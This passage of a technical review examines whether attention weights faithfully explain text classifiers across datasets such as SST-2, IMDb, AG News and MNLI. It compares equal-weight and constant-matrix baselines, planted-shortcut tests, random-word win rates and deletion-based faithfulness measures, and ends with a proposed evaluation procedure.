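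DistilBERT was pretrained on large amounts of text using learned attention. Equal weights could therefore lower its accuracy because the task needs attention, or because the pretrained layers no longer receive the kind of input they were trained on. So the results don't establish that a transformer needs attention a little for sentiment and a lot for inference.

How far the two are mixed depends on how Neely and colleagues imposed the equal weights. They describe the test as Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline, which suggests they fine-tuned the network with equal weights already in place. They don't state this outright in either version of their paper, or specify which layers they changed. If they did fine-tune it that way, the other parameters had some chance to adapt, but far less than during pretraining.

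The pattern of losses gives some evidence that damage to pretraining does not fully explain them. A model trained on half a million pairs can repair more of that damage than one trained on fewer than 10,000 sentences, yet the losses are smallest on the two small datasets. However, DistilBERT had little advantage to lose on those datasets. With learned attention, it beats the BiLSTM by less than two points on sentiment, about six on Quora and SNLI, and eleven on MNLI. If pretraining helps mainly with inference, damaging it would also hurt mainly inference.

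The input format probably adds to DistilBERT's losses on the inference datasets. DistilBERT receives both sentences as one sequence with a separator between them, so equal weights average the premise and hypothesis together. The BiLSTM classifier keeps a separate average for each sentence and can compare them. With equal weights in both networks, DistilBERT, despite its pretraining, scores 3.4 points below the BiLSTM on SNLI and 6.0 below on MNLI. On the other three datasets, the two are within half a point.

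### Constant matrices

Equal weights are a drastic replacement because they discard everything a head has learned, including habits that don't depend on the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, kept those habits. For each head, they averaged its attention matrices over the unlabeled training texts of a task, and then used this one average for every text:

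$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(i)}$$

The entry $C_{tu}$ is the weight that position $t$ typically gives to position $u$, regardless of the words there. Constant matrices therefore preserve positional patterns that equal weights would lose. If a head always attends to the previous word, its constant matrix does too, so information from "not" still reaches "good" in "not good". But a constant matrix can't give extra weight to "terrible" wherever it occurs. In one of the models, about 90% of the constant matrices put most of their weight on the token itself or its neighbors, and about 40% put most of it on the special markers at the start and end of the input.

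Hassid and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze the pretrained parameters and trained only a small classifier on top, because they wanted to study the pretrained models themselves. When they replaced all the attention matrices with constant ones, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to the original scores. To replace only half, they first trained a mixing weight between each head's ordinary and constant matrix, then replaced the matrices in the heads where the constant one had the most weight. Performance barely fell, and a few models improved.

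The results differ greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. The next table gives the scores for the base version of RoBERTa. It also includes scores for a replacement matrix whose weights decline with distance and for the removal of all heads. The last column is a rough estimate, based on the rounded scores, of the share of the gap between "no heads" and "original" that the constant matrices recover.

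| Task | Original | Constant average | Distance only | No heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
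| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

SST-2 and MNLI scores are accuracies. CoLA uses a correlation that is 0 for guessing, and the other three tasks use F1.

Constant attention matrices are nearly enough for labeling parts of speech and finding names, where the neighboring words usually determine the answer. They recover about two thirds of the performance that the attention heads add on SST-2, but only a quarter on MNLI, where the model has to match words that can be anywhere in two sentences. In the large version of RoBERTa, they recover about a third on SST-2 and an eighth on MNLI. It hardly matters which text the matrices are averaged over, since matrices from MNLI work as well on SST-2 as matrices from SST-2 itself.

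CoLA is a single-text task, yet it has by far the largest relative loss, about a third of its score. (Hassid and colleagues say that no loss exceeds 20%, which seems to mean points rather than a share of the score.) Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on how its words fit together, and a model can't judge that from a few telling words. So the number of input texts is an imperfect guide to how much a transformer depends on its attention.

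The table also provides direct evidence of damage to pretraining. The constant average and the distance-only matrix both ignore the input, but on SST-2 the constant average scores 0.87 and the distance-only matrix 0.79, slightly below the model with no heads at all. The constant average does better because it gives each head a pattern that suits the head's other parameters. A need for input-dependent attention can't explain the gap, since neither model has any. Equal weights, which Hassid and colleagues did not test, would probably do similar damage to the distance rule without fine-tuning, because they suit those parameters no better.

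A further experiment is consistent with this. When the task was to guess masked words, constant matrices hurt BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa much more than they had on the other tasks. They hurt ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task, less than half as much. Hassid and colleagues infer that guessing masked words doesn't require more attention than the other tasks, and that the other three models had specialized in guessing masked words and adapted poorly to any change.

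They suggest that explanations based on attention matrices "might not be crucial for models' success", since the models do reasonably well without input-dependent weights. As with BiLSTMs, this conclusion does not follow, because a model with constant matrices may reach the same label in a different way. They also found that the models with the best original scores lost the most performance.

### Shuffling a trained model

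Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT normally and then shuffled its attention weights, first in one layer and then in progressively more. Accuracy fell substantially on both single texts and pairs. They attribute the drop to the fact that self-attention always compares tokens with one another, so it does more than act as a gate even when there is only one text.

A simpler explanation is that shuffling a layer of BERT changes the states that all later layers receive, while shuffling the weights of a BiLSTM classifier leaves every hidden state intact and affects only the final average. In BERT, a head that normally passes "not" to the next word would pass it to a random position instead, and such errors would accumulate across layers whether or not self-attention is a gate.

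BERT's large losses from shuffling attention weights are consistent with DistilBERT's loss of one or two points on sentiment when trained with equal weights. Shuffling measures how much a trained model uses attention, while training with equal weights comes closer to measuring how much the task needs it. A transformer can use attention heavily for a task that barely needs it, as the BiLSTM did on IMDb, and has more opportunity to do so because attention shapes every layer.

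In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) made the same change at different points in training. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters and replaced the quarter of its heads whose patterns varied least from text to text with constant averages. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

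| When a quarter of the heads became constant | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Between 25% and 60% of the way through training | 0.7% |
| 75% of the way through | 0.9% |
| After training | 8.2% |

The model uses the way these heads respond to the input, since fixing them at the end of training raises perplexity by 8.2%. But it hardly needs those responses, because most of the increase disappears if the other parameters have time to adjust, and even the last quarter of training is enough. The increase would surely be larger for heads that vary more, both with and without that adjustment.

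The losses that Neely and colleagues report should fall between these two kinds of measurement. Fine-tuning lets a pretrained model adapt somewhat to equal weights, but SST-2 provides only a few thousand sentences for this. The true need for attention may therefore be smaller than the losses in their table, especially on the small datasets.

### Transformers without pretraining

Training a transformer from scratch avoids the problem of damaging its pretraining. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci et al., 2025) trained three kinds of transformer this way. The first was standard. In the second, the parameters that produce queries and keys stayed at their random starting values, so the attention weights still depended on the input but training could not adjust them directly. The third replaced attention with a random matrix that mixes the tokens and stays fixed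 during training and across texts. Its entries can be negative, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense, but the model is a good test of whether input-dependent weights are needed.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Standard | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, positive or negative | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Looking up the value paired with a key | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
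| Repeatedly finding what followed a token's last occurrence | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |

Fixed random mixing cannot look things up, because the position of the right answer changes with every input. But on Yelp it scores two points higher than the standard transformer. Dong and colleagues conclude that the words of a review, taken together, largely determine its sentiment. They propose using this kind of model to test whether a task requires reasoning over the context.

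The Yelp result is weaker than it looks because the standard transformer is not very good. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that averaged word embeddings scored 93.6% on Yelp reviews with the same two labels. The standard transformer apparently never learned attention weights that worked better than averaging, so removing them took away no benefit.

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. Freezing the attention parameters at their random starting values made little difference to transformers trained from scratch, except on Pathfinder, a visual line-tracing task. Accuracy on a retrieval task was 0.78 either way, and freezing helped on the small images of CIFAR-10. The paper takes this as a sign that transformers learn attention poorly from labels alone, rather than as evidence that the tasks don't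 need it.

It is hard to measure whether a dataset needs learned attention when the model is a transformer. Replacing a pretrained model's attention weights with equal weights may damage what it learned in pretraining, and a model trained from scratch may never learn useful attention. If the model trained from scratch performs no better with learned weights than with equal ones, averaging could be enough for the dataset, or training could have failed to find anything better.

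A fair comparison would pretrain two models on the same text, one with learned attention and one without, and then fine-tune both. Hassid and colleagues cite several earlier models, such as FNet and gMLP, that were pretrained with fixed mixing and still performed competitively. Li and colleagues come close to this comparison, since the heads in their models became constant halfway through pretraining, before fine-tuning on specific tasks. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three fine-tuning runs. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

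| Model | Task | Ordinary attention | A quarter constant | Half constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | SST-2 | 86.39 | 86.54 | 86.77 |
| 124 million parameters | BoolQ | 71.40 | 70.62 | 70.84 |
| 1 billion parameters | SST-2 | 91.44 | 91.63 | 90.98 |
| 1 billion parameters | BoolQ | 75.98 | 75.27 | 75.68 |

None of these differences is clearly larger than the noise. Performance drops slightly more on BoolQ than on SST-2 in three of the four comparisons, but the contrast is far smaller than the one between sentiment and inference in DistilBERT. This is probably because at least half of the heads still respond to the input, which may be enough to match a question with a passage. The smaller model with constant heads even outperformed the ordinary one on a lookup task. After training with eight key-value pairs, it found the right value among 64 pairs 54% of the time, compared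 with at most 29% for the ordinary model. Dong and colleagues saw lookup fail because they had fixed every head.

Less learned attention can be removed from a model that is already fully trained before its accuracy drops. When Li and colleagues fixed 10% of the attention heads in Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, without further training, accuracy on five tasks changed by between −1.1 and +0.3 points. Accuracy fell further when they fixed a larger share of the heads.

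The experiments on BERT and its relatives date from 2019 to 2022, and much larger language models have since overtaken them. Newer work suggests that individual heads remain replaceable, but it provides little evidence about which datasets need attention. Dong and colleagues tested one sentiment dataset and no topic or inference dataset, while Li and colleagues included sentiment and questions but no topic labels. Fixing all the heads early in pretraining and then fine-tuning on AG News, IMDb and MNLI would provide the missing evidence.

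### Improving attention instead of removing it

If classifying news topics depends less on attention than classifying sentiment does, better attention weights should also help less on news. Results in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) seem to support this. The paper's method, AttCal, deletes tokens at random, favoring those with high attention weights. It then measures how far each deletion moves an embedding of the text, which a separate module has learned from the task's labels. Training raises the attention on tokens whose deletion moves the embedding most, and changes only the attention parameters of the pretrained network.

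With RoBERTa, the gain is 0.25 points on AG News, 0.95 on SST-2 and 2.40 on IMDb. This is the expected order, but it doesn't hold in the paper's other results.

| Model | Gain on AG News | Gain on IMDb | Gain on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.25 | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 5.3 | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12.6 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
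| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.1 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| ChatGLM4-9B | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

AG News gains more than IMDb in six of the seven larger models, although Liu writes that the improvements are larger on longer texts such as IMDb reviews. In a second RoBERTa experiment, AG News gains 1.7 points and SST-2 gains 0.7, whereas in the first, AG News gains less than SST-2. Ordinary RoBERTa's score on AG News also differs between the two experiments, at 91.87% in one and 83.1% in the other.

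The gains seem to depend mainly on how poor the original model was. On SST-2, the model that started at 68.2% gained 15.0 points, while the two that started above 86% gained about one point each. The other four fall in between, with gains that shrink in almost perfect order as starting accuracy rises. Llama2-7B started at 57.5% on AG News, a dataset on which averaged word embeddings can reach over 90%. A model that far behind hasn't learned the task, and any training with labels would probably help it. Liu would need to compare AttCal with ordinary training of the same parameters on the same labels to show that the attention weights were the problem.

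These gains therefore can't be used to rank the datasets by their need for attention. Higher accuracy also wouldn't make the new weights a faithful explanation. Faithfulness is a separate property, which evaluations such as *ICE* (2026) test on each dataset individually.

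## Testing explanation methods on several datasets

Researchers can check a heatmap directly if they know in advance which words a model has to rely on. To ensure this, they can choose or build a dataset where certain words decide the label.

### Words that the task requires

Pruthi and colleagues, who penalized translation models for attending to the right source words, also applied their penalty to four binary classification tasks. The first is to identify gender from Wikipedia biographies, where pronouns alone determine the labels. The second is the surgeon-or-physician task, where words that reveal gender help. The third adds a random Wikipedia sentence to each SST review, so only the review is relevant to sentiment. The fourth is to predict from recommendation letters whether a student got into graduate school, where the student's rank and percentile help.

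The table gives the results for a BiLSTM classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Required words, share of text | Accuracy without them | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on them | Strong penalty: accuracy / attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.6 | 63.3 | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / under 0.01 |
| Surgeon or physician | 6.5 | 93.3 | 96.4 / 50.3 | 96.7 / under 0.01 |
| Review plus Wikipedia | 45.5 | 49.1 | 76.9 / 77.7 | 61.0 / 0.07 |
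| Recommendation letters | 1.6 | 74.7 | 77.5 / 4.9 | 74.2 / under 0.01 |

With ordinary training, attention does very well on the gender task, where it puts 97% of the weight on 8% of the words. In the letters, it puts only 5% on the ranks and percentiles, but this isn't necessarily a failure, because the rest of the letter is enough for 74.7% accuracy.

The penalized models show how much a heatmap can leave out, which also depends on the dataset. On the first two tasks, the BiLSTM puts almost no attention on the required words and loses no accuracy, but on the reviews it loses 16 points. Pruthi and colleagues call this task the only exception and suggest that the smaller models lack the capacity to keep attention off the required words and still classify accurately, since BERT still scores over 90%. But the letters look like a second exception, because under the strong penalty the BiLSTM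 does no better there than a model without access to the ranks.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the models still use the pronouns despite the penalty. After training on the gender task, they set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so the neighboring hidden states contained the information from the pronouns. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%, so it had been using the pronouns through their tiny weights. Their embeddings had become much larger during training, which compensated for those weights. Both methods should be easier with a handful of pronouns than with the thousands of words that can express an opinion, which may be why the reviews were harder.

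*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a similar test with a very different result. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. But the articles, which make up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention, so equal weights would have produced nearly the same heatmap.

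Redundancy could explain this. A review has many articles and each one reveals the label, so a plain average works well and training does little to concentrate the weights. But pronouns make up almost the same share of the gender biographies and also determine the label, and attention identified them easily there. The two models may differ in ways that matter, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. Attention can still look nearly perfect or useless depending on which dataset with known answers is used to test it.

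### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in three real datasets and checked which explanation methods found them. They used SST-2, IMDb and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments in which one toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- One word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
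- Two words determine the label by their order.

They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged datasets correctly classified at least 99.7% of test texts with a shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The first group must therefore have used the planted words.

The score is the share of a method's top-ranked words that were planted, counting only the top word for the first kind of shortcut and the top two for the others. The table follows the order of the list above. The gradient row uses the length of each word's gradient vector. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, which gives a signed value. Integrated Gradients here starts from an input of zeros for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT.

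| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDb | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
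| BERT, gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The ranking of methods changes with the dataset even when the model and the kind of shortcut stay the same. When the model is an LSTM and the shortcut is a word that needs a partner, gradient times input comes second of the four methods on SST-2 and last on IMDb. Integrated Gradients comes third on SST-2 and first on Toxicity. Most of these differences don't show up with the single-word shortcut, because three of the four methods find it every time in the LSTM on all three datasets.

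The model matters even more. The plain gradient is the worst method for the LSTM in most columns, but for BERT it is the best or within 0.01 of the best in every column.

These scores come from one training run per model, so small differences may not mean much. Bastings and colleagues also left attention out of the comparison, although their LSTM has the same kind of attention layer as Jain and Wallace's. A planted word is an extreme case because it never occurs in ordinary text and determines the label on its own. The test is therefore more relevant to a hospital record with a few decisive words than to a news article with dozens of moderately useful ones.

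### A baseline of random words

On ordinary datasets, the correct explanation for a prediction is unknown. A common test keeps only the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction stays the same. But if the text is redundant, almost any words would preserve the prediction, so a high score would be little evidence that the explanation is correct.

*ICE*, a framework that Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty published in March 2026, deals with this by comparing the chosen words with random ones. It first measures how much of the prediction the chosen words $r$ retain:

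$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(r)$ is the score when only the chosen words remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty text. A value of 1 means the chosen words preserve the full text's score, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. The procedure then repeats the measurement for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the chosen words beat.

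In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest, and these two words alone score 0.72. An empty text scores 0.50, so NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If the pair scores higher than 46 of the 50 random pairs, the win rate is 92%.

A single short text like this one can't provide much evidence. The framework calculates the p-value by adding one to the number of random sets that did at least as well and dividing by 51, which gives 5/51, or about 0.10. Five words form only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws would pick "gorgeous" and "seductive". Ties do not count as wins, so even the best possible pair would win only about 90% of the time. The evidence has to come from averaging over many texts, and Basu and Chakraborty use 500 per dataset.

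They also test infilling, a second way of removing words. It replaces the unselected words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding a list of words that indicate a label. In the example, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61, an NSR of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%. They call this result weakly faithful, although their threshold for "faithful" is 60%.

### Win rates on four datasets

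Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. e-SNLI is SNLI with added human explanations. The table gives attention's win rates in percent, with deletion before the slash and infilling after it.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
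|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
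| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Mean | 57.2 / 53.1 | 68.8 / 74.5 | 73.5 / 65.8 | 56.4 / 54.3 |

Mistral's attention appears highly faithful on IMDb, with win rates of 84% and 90%. On AG News, it is about as good as random words under deletion and worse under infilling, so testing only on IMDb would be misleading. GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern, with its best results on AG News and its worst on IMDb.

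Attention still compares well with gradients. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method do worse than random words, and only four of those involve attention. But which method is better can depend on the dataset. For Llama 3.1, attention beats gradients 53% to 46% on SST-2 but loses 85% to 97% on e-SNLI.

Text length probably explains part of the contrast between datasets. Suppose that a model's score depends on the average evidence of the words it still has, and that an explanation picks words whose average is $\delta$ standard deviations above that of the whole text. Random sets vary less when they contain more words, so the same advantage beats more of them. If the explanation keeps $m$ of $T$ tokens, the expected win rate is roughly

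$$\Phi\left(\delta \sqrt{\frac{m}{1 - m/T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.25$, the win rate is 71% for a sentence of 19 tokens and 95% for a review of 179. A slight disadvantage grows in the same way, which could be why IMDb has the widest range of the four datasets. So a win rate of 95% on IMDb doesn't have to mean that attention picks better words there than on SST-2.

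The BERT results in an appendix of the same paper fit this pattern. Attention did significantly better than random words on 33% of IMDb reviews but on no SST-2 sentences. The ranking of methods also reverses, with LIME retaining the most of the prediction on SST-2 and gradients retaining the most on IMDb.

### Why deletion and infilling disagree

On SST-2, deletion gives higher win rates than infilling for six of the seven models. On IMDb, infilling gives higher rates for four of them, by more than 20 points for both Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while infilling keeps its normal length. Two remaining words such as "gorgeous seductive" still read like a comment on a film, but about 36 words from different parts of a review are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may depend little on which words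 remain.

Infilling has a different problem on short texts. The inserted words carry evidence of their own, and when a 19-token sentence has only about 15 of them, one strong word can change the score. A long review has more than 140, so their effects should mostly cancel out. This would make infilling noisier on short texts and push its win rates toward 50%.

The choice of method moves five of the 28 attention results across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The largest difference is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate drops from 86% to 43%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating disagreement as uncertainty, which seems sensible because neither method is clearly right.

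Infilling has an extra problem on AG News because the list of excluded words contains no topic words, so an inserted word can point to a news category. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that this rarely happens, and in their check, the win rates of affected and unaffected texts differed by three points, which was not significant. But the list for a topic dataset should include topic words.

### Win rates and the need for attention

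Under deletion, the mean win rates roughly follow the datasets' need for attention. AG News and SST-2 have the lowest means. IMDb, where equal weights may lower a BiLSTM's score by about a point, comes next, followed by SNLI, where they lower DistilBERT's by ten. This pattern is only weak evidence that attention explains more where models need it more. With infilling, the mean is higher for IMDb than for e-SNLI, and higher for AG News than for SST-2. GPT-2 has its highest win rate on AG News with both methods, although no dataset needs attention less. Equal weights also lowered DistilBERT's score less on IMDb than on SST-2.

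The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. The equal-weights experiments trained classifiers for each task, whereas Basu and Chakraborty prompted existing language models for a label. Some of those models could barely do the tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified 52% of SST-2 sentences correctly, about the same as guessing, and 31% of e-SNLI pairs. An explanation of a bad prediction can be faithful, but it is weak evidence of what the task requires.

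The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of model. On SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts, a wider range than across all seven models in the table. On AG News, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 47% to 73% over three prompts, while its attention's win rate fell from 71% to 59%. Comparing datasets therefore requires several prompts for each one, because the wording could otherwise produce the whole difference.

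### Evidence for and against a label

An explanation gets a higher win rate by finding words that preserve the prediction. The win rate doesn't directly test whether the darkest word in a heatmap supports the label or counts against it. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which it does.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often this causes problems on nine datasets, covering sentiment, topics, duplicate questions, inference, and questions about stories and images. For each input, they removed the item with the largest weight. They counted a violation if the model became more confident in its original prediction, because the heatmap had presented that item as a reason for the prediction.

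The table gives the violation rates in percent for three of the datasets. The gradient is the one Serrano and Smith used, and its sign shows whether the item supports the label.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight with the gradient's sign | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight times the gradient's size | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight times gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

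Attention's top word fails on nearly a third of Yelp reviews and does barely better on AG News. Averaged over all datasets and non-transformer models, attention has a violation rate of 30.9%, compared with 42.5% for a random explanation.

These rates don't quite mean that the top word opposes the label 30% of the time. In a model without an encoder, deleting a word moves the weighted sum away from that word's evidence, as in Serrano and Smith's erasures. Suppose the weighted evidence for the predicted label sums to 2, and the top word has a weight of 0.4 and evidence of 1. Removing the word raises the sum to 2.67, which counts as a violation even though the word supports the label. This may be why adding the correct sign only halves the violations on Yelp. The test also ignores the size of the change, and many changes may be tiny on AG News, where models are usually confident.

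Still, the lack of a sign is a problem for mixed reviews. Liu and colleagues show a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model classifies as negative. In a made-up example of such a case, suppose "good" and "horrible" each have a weight of 0.4, with evidence of +2 and −4 respectively for the positive class, and the other words have no evidence. The weighted sum is −0.8, so the probability of "positive" is 31%. Without "good" it would be 7%. The heatmap shades both words equally, so a reader can't tell that "good" is the main reason the model isn't more confident.

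In a one-sided review, a reader can usually guess the sign from the word. Guessing works less well when the model has misread a phrase such as "not good", which is when an explanation would be most useful. A dataset of mostly one-sided texts will therefore make unsigned heatmaps look better than they are. Reporting results for mixed texts separately would help.

### How many words must go

Serrano and Smith's test, which removes items until the predicted label changes, can also be used to compare datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran a version of it on five of Jain and Wallace's datasets in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), and averaged the results over five encoders and two kinds of attention. The table compares removing items in order of attention weight with removing them in order of weight times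 gradient.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Labels that change without the top word (%): attention / product | Words removed before the label changes (%): attention / product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 16.7 / 24.1 | 45 / 33 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 22 | 4.5 / 6.0 | 88 / 77 |
| AG News | 34 | 3.5 / 5.2 | 59 / 46 |
| IMDb | 185 | 6.6 / 10.3 | 38 / 17 |
| Anemia | 2,180 | 3.0 / 4.3 | 28 / 10 |

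The two measures conflict on Anemia. Removing only the top word changes the fewest labels there, but Anemia also needs the smallest share of words removed to change a label. Both results mostly reflect length, since one word is a tiny part of a discharge summary, and 28% of a summary is about 610 tokens. Neither result shows whether attention works better on hospital records than on news.

Comparing two orders on the same dataset is more informative. On AG News, attention needs about 1.3 times as many removals as the product. On IMDb it needs 2.2 times as many, and on Anemia 2.8 times. Anemia is one of the datasets that most clearly need attention, so a model can need its attention weights while they still rank the words badly. (The ratio can't be large on the tweets, where even the better order removes 77% of the words.)

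Chrysostomou and Aletras also propose a remedy, which multiplies each attention weight by a learned score for the word that does not depend on context. With the product order, its simplest version reduces the share of words removed on all five datasets, for example from 46% to 31% on AG News and from 10% to 2% on Anemia. With attention alone, it helps on four datasets and makes SST slightly worse. But the remedy looks worse when only the top word by attention is removed, which changes fewer labels than before on every dataset except the tweets. Part of the reason is that the learned score also scales words in the new model, and the gradient reflects this score while the attention weight does not. A test with one dataset and one measure could therefore suggest either that the remedy helps or that it hurts.

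Their results for other methods also vary by dataset. With BERT and additive attention, ranking words by leaving them out one at a time works better than Integrated Gradients on four datasets but worse on AG News. With another attention function, it works better on AG News too.

Redundancy complicates all such tests. If two words carry the same information, an explanation may rank only one of them highly, and removing that word changes nothing. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore masked words in stages. At each stage they masked the words with the highest importance scores, retrained the model and recomputed the scores, so that the second word could move up the ranking. A measure passes if the retrained model does worse than one trained on texts with random words masked. They tested four measures, including attention,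 on eight datasets, and concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

Retraining changes the model that the explanation is supposed to describe. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by training a model on masked texts from the start. The procedure still recomputes the scores at every stage to account for redundancy and compares the results with random masking.

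### Tests that fail on new tasks

If a test of explanations works only on some datasets, its verdict may differ between datasets because of the test rather than the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined this problem in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They studied explanations that language models write in words, but the same problem applies to attention weights.

One test of metrics for explanations edited what a model believed, so that the reason for its answer was known. For example, one edit makes a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another makes it believe that she is a lawyer. Both edited models answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons, so the explanation that fits one is wrong for the other. A good metric should give the fitting explanation a higher score, which a metric that scored at random would do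 half the time.

They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with filler and measures how much the prediction changes. With Qwen, this metric gave the fitting explanation the better score in 82% of fact-checking cases but only 43% of object-counting cases. With Gemma, the fact-checking figure was 28%. Only the metric based on paraphrasing scored above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, and its advantage was statistically significant in just five of them. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no metric did significantly better than chance.

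Some of these failures may come from the edits, which seem to have worked poorly on a task about analogies. But Zaman and Srivastava found that the edits for fact-checking worked almost every time, so failed edits can't explain the difference between Qwen and Gemma on that task. Researchers should therefore check a faithfulness test on each kind of dataset where they plan to use it, for instance by planting a shortcut.

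### A procedure for choosing datasets

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about attention as explanation:

1. Measure the need for attention by training with equal weights, and its use by imposing equal weights after normal training.
2. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and compare the attention weights as well as the accuracy.
3. Compare the explanation with random sets of words of the same size, using both deletion and infilling.
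4. Include short and long texts for each type of label, so that length and label type do not vary together. Add at least one dataset with planted words.
5. Report every dataset separately.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary. Measuring the gap on IMDb with a standard error of half a point would take four runs per version with the spread that Vashishth and colleagues reported, and about 13 with the spread in Neely and colleagues' results.

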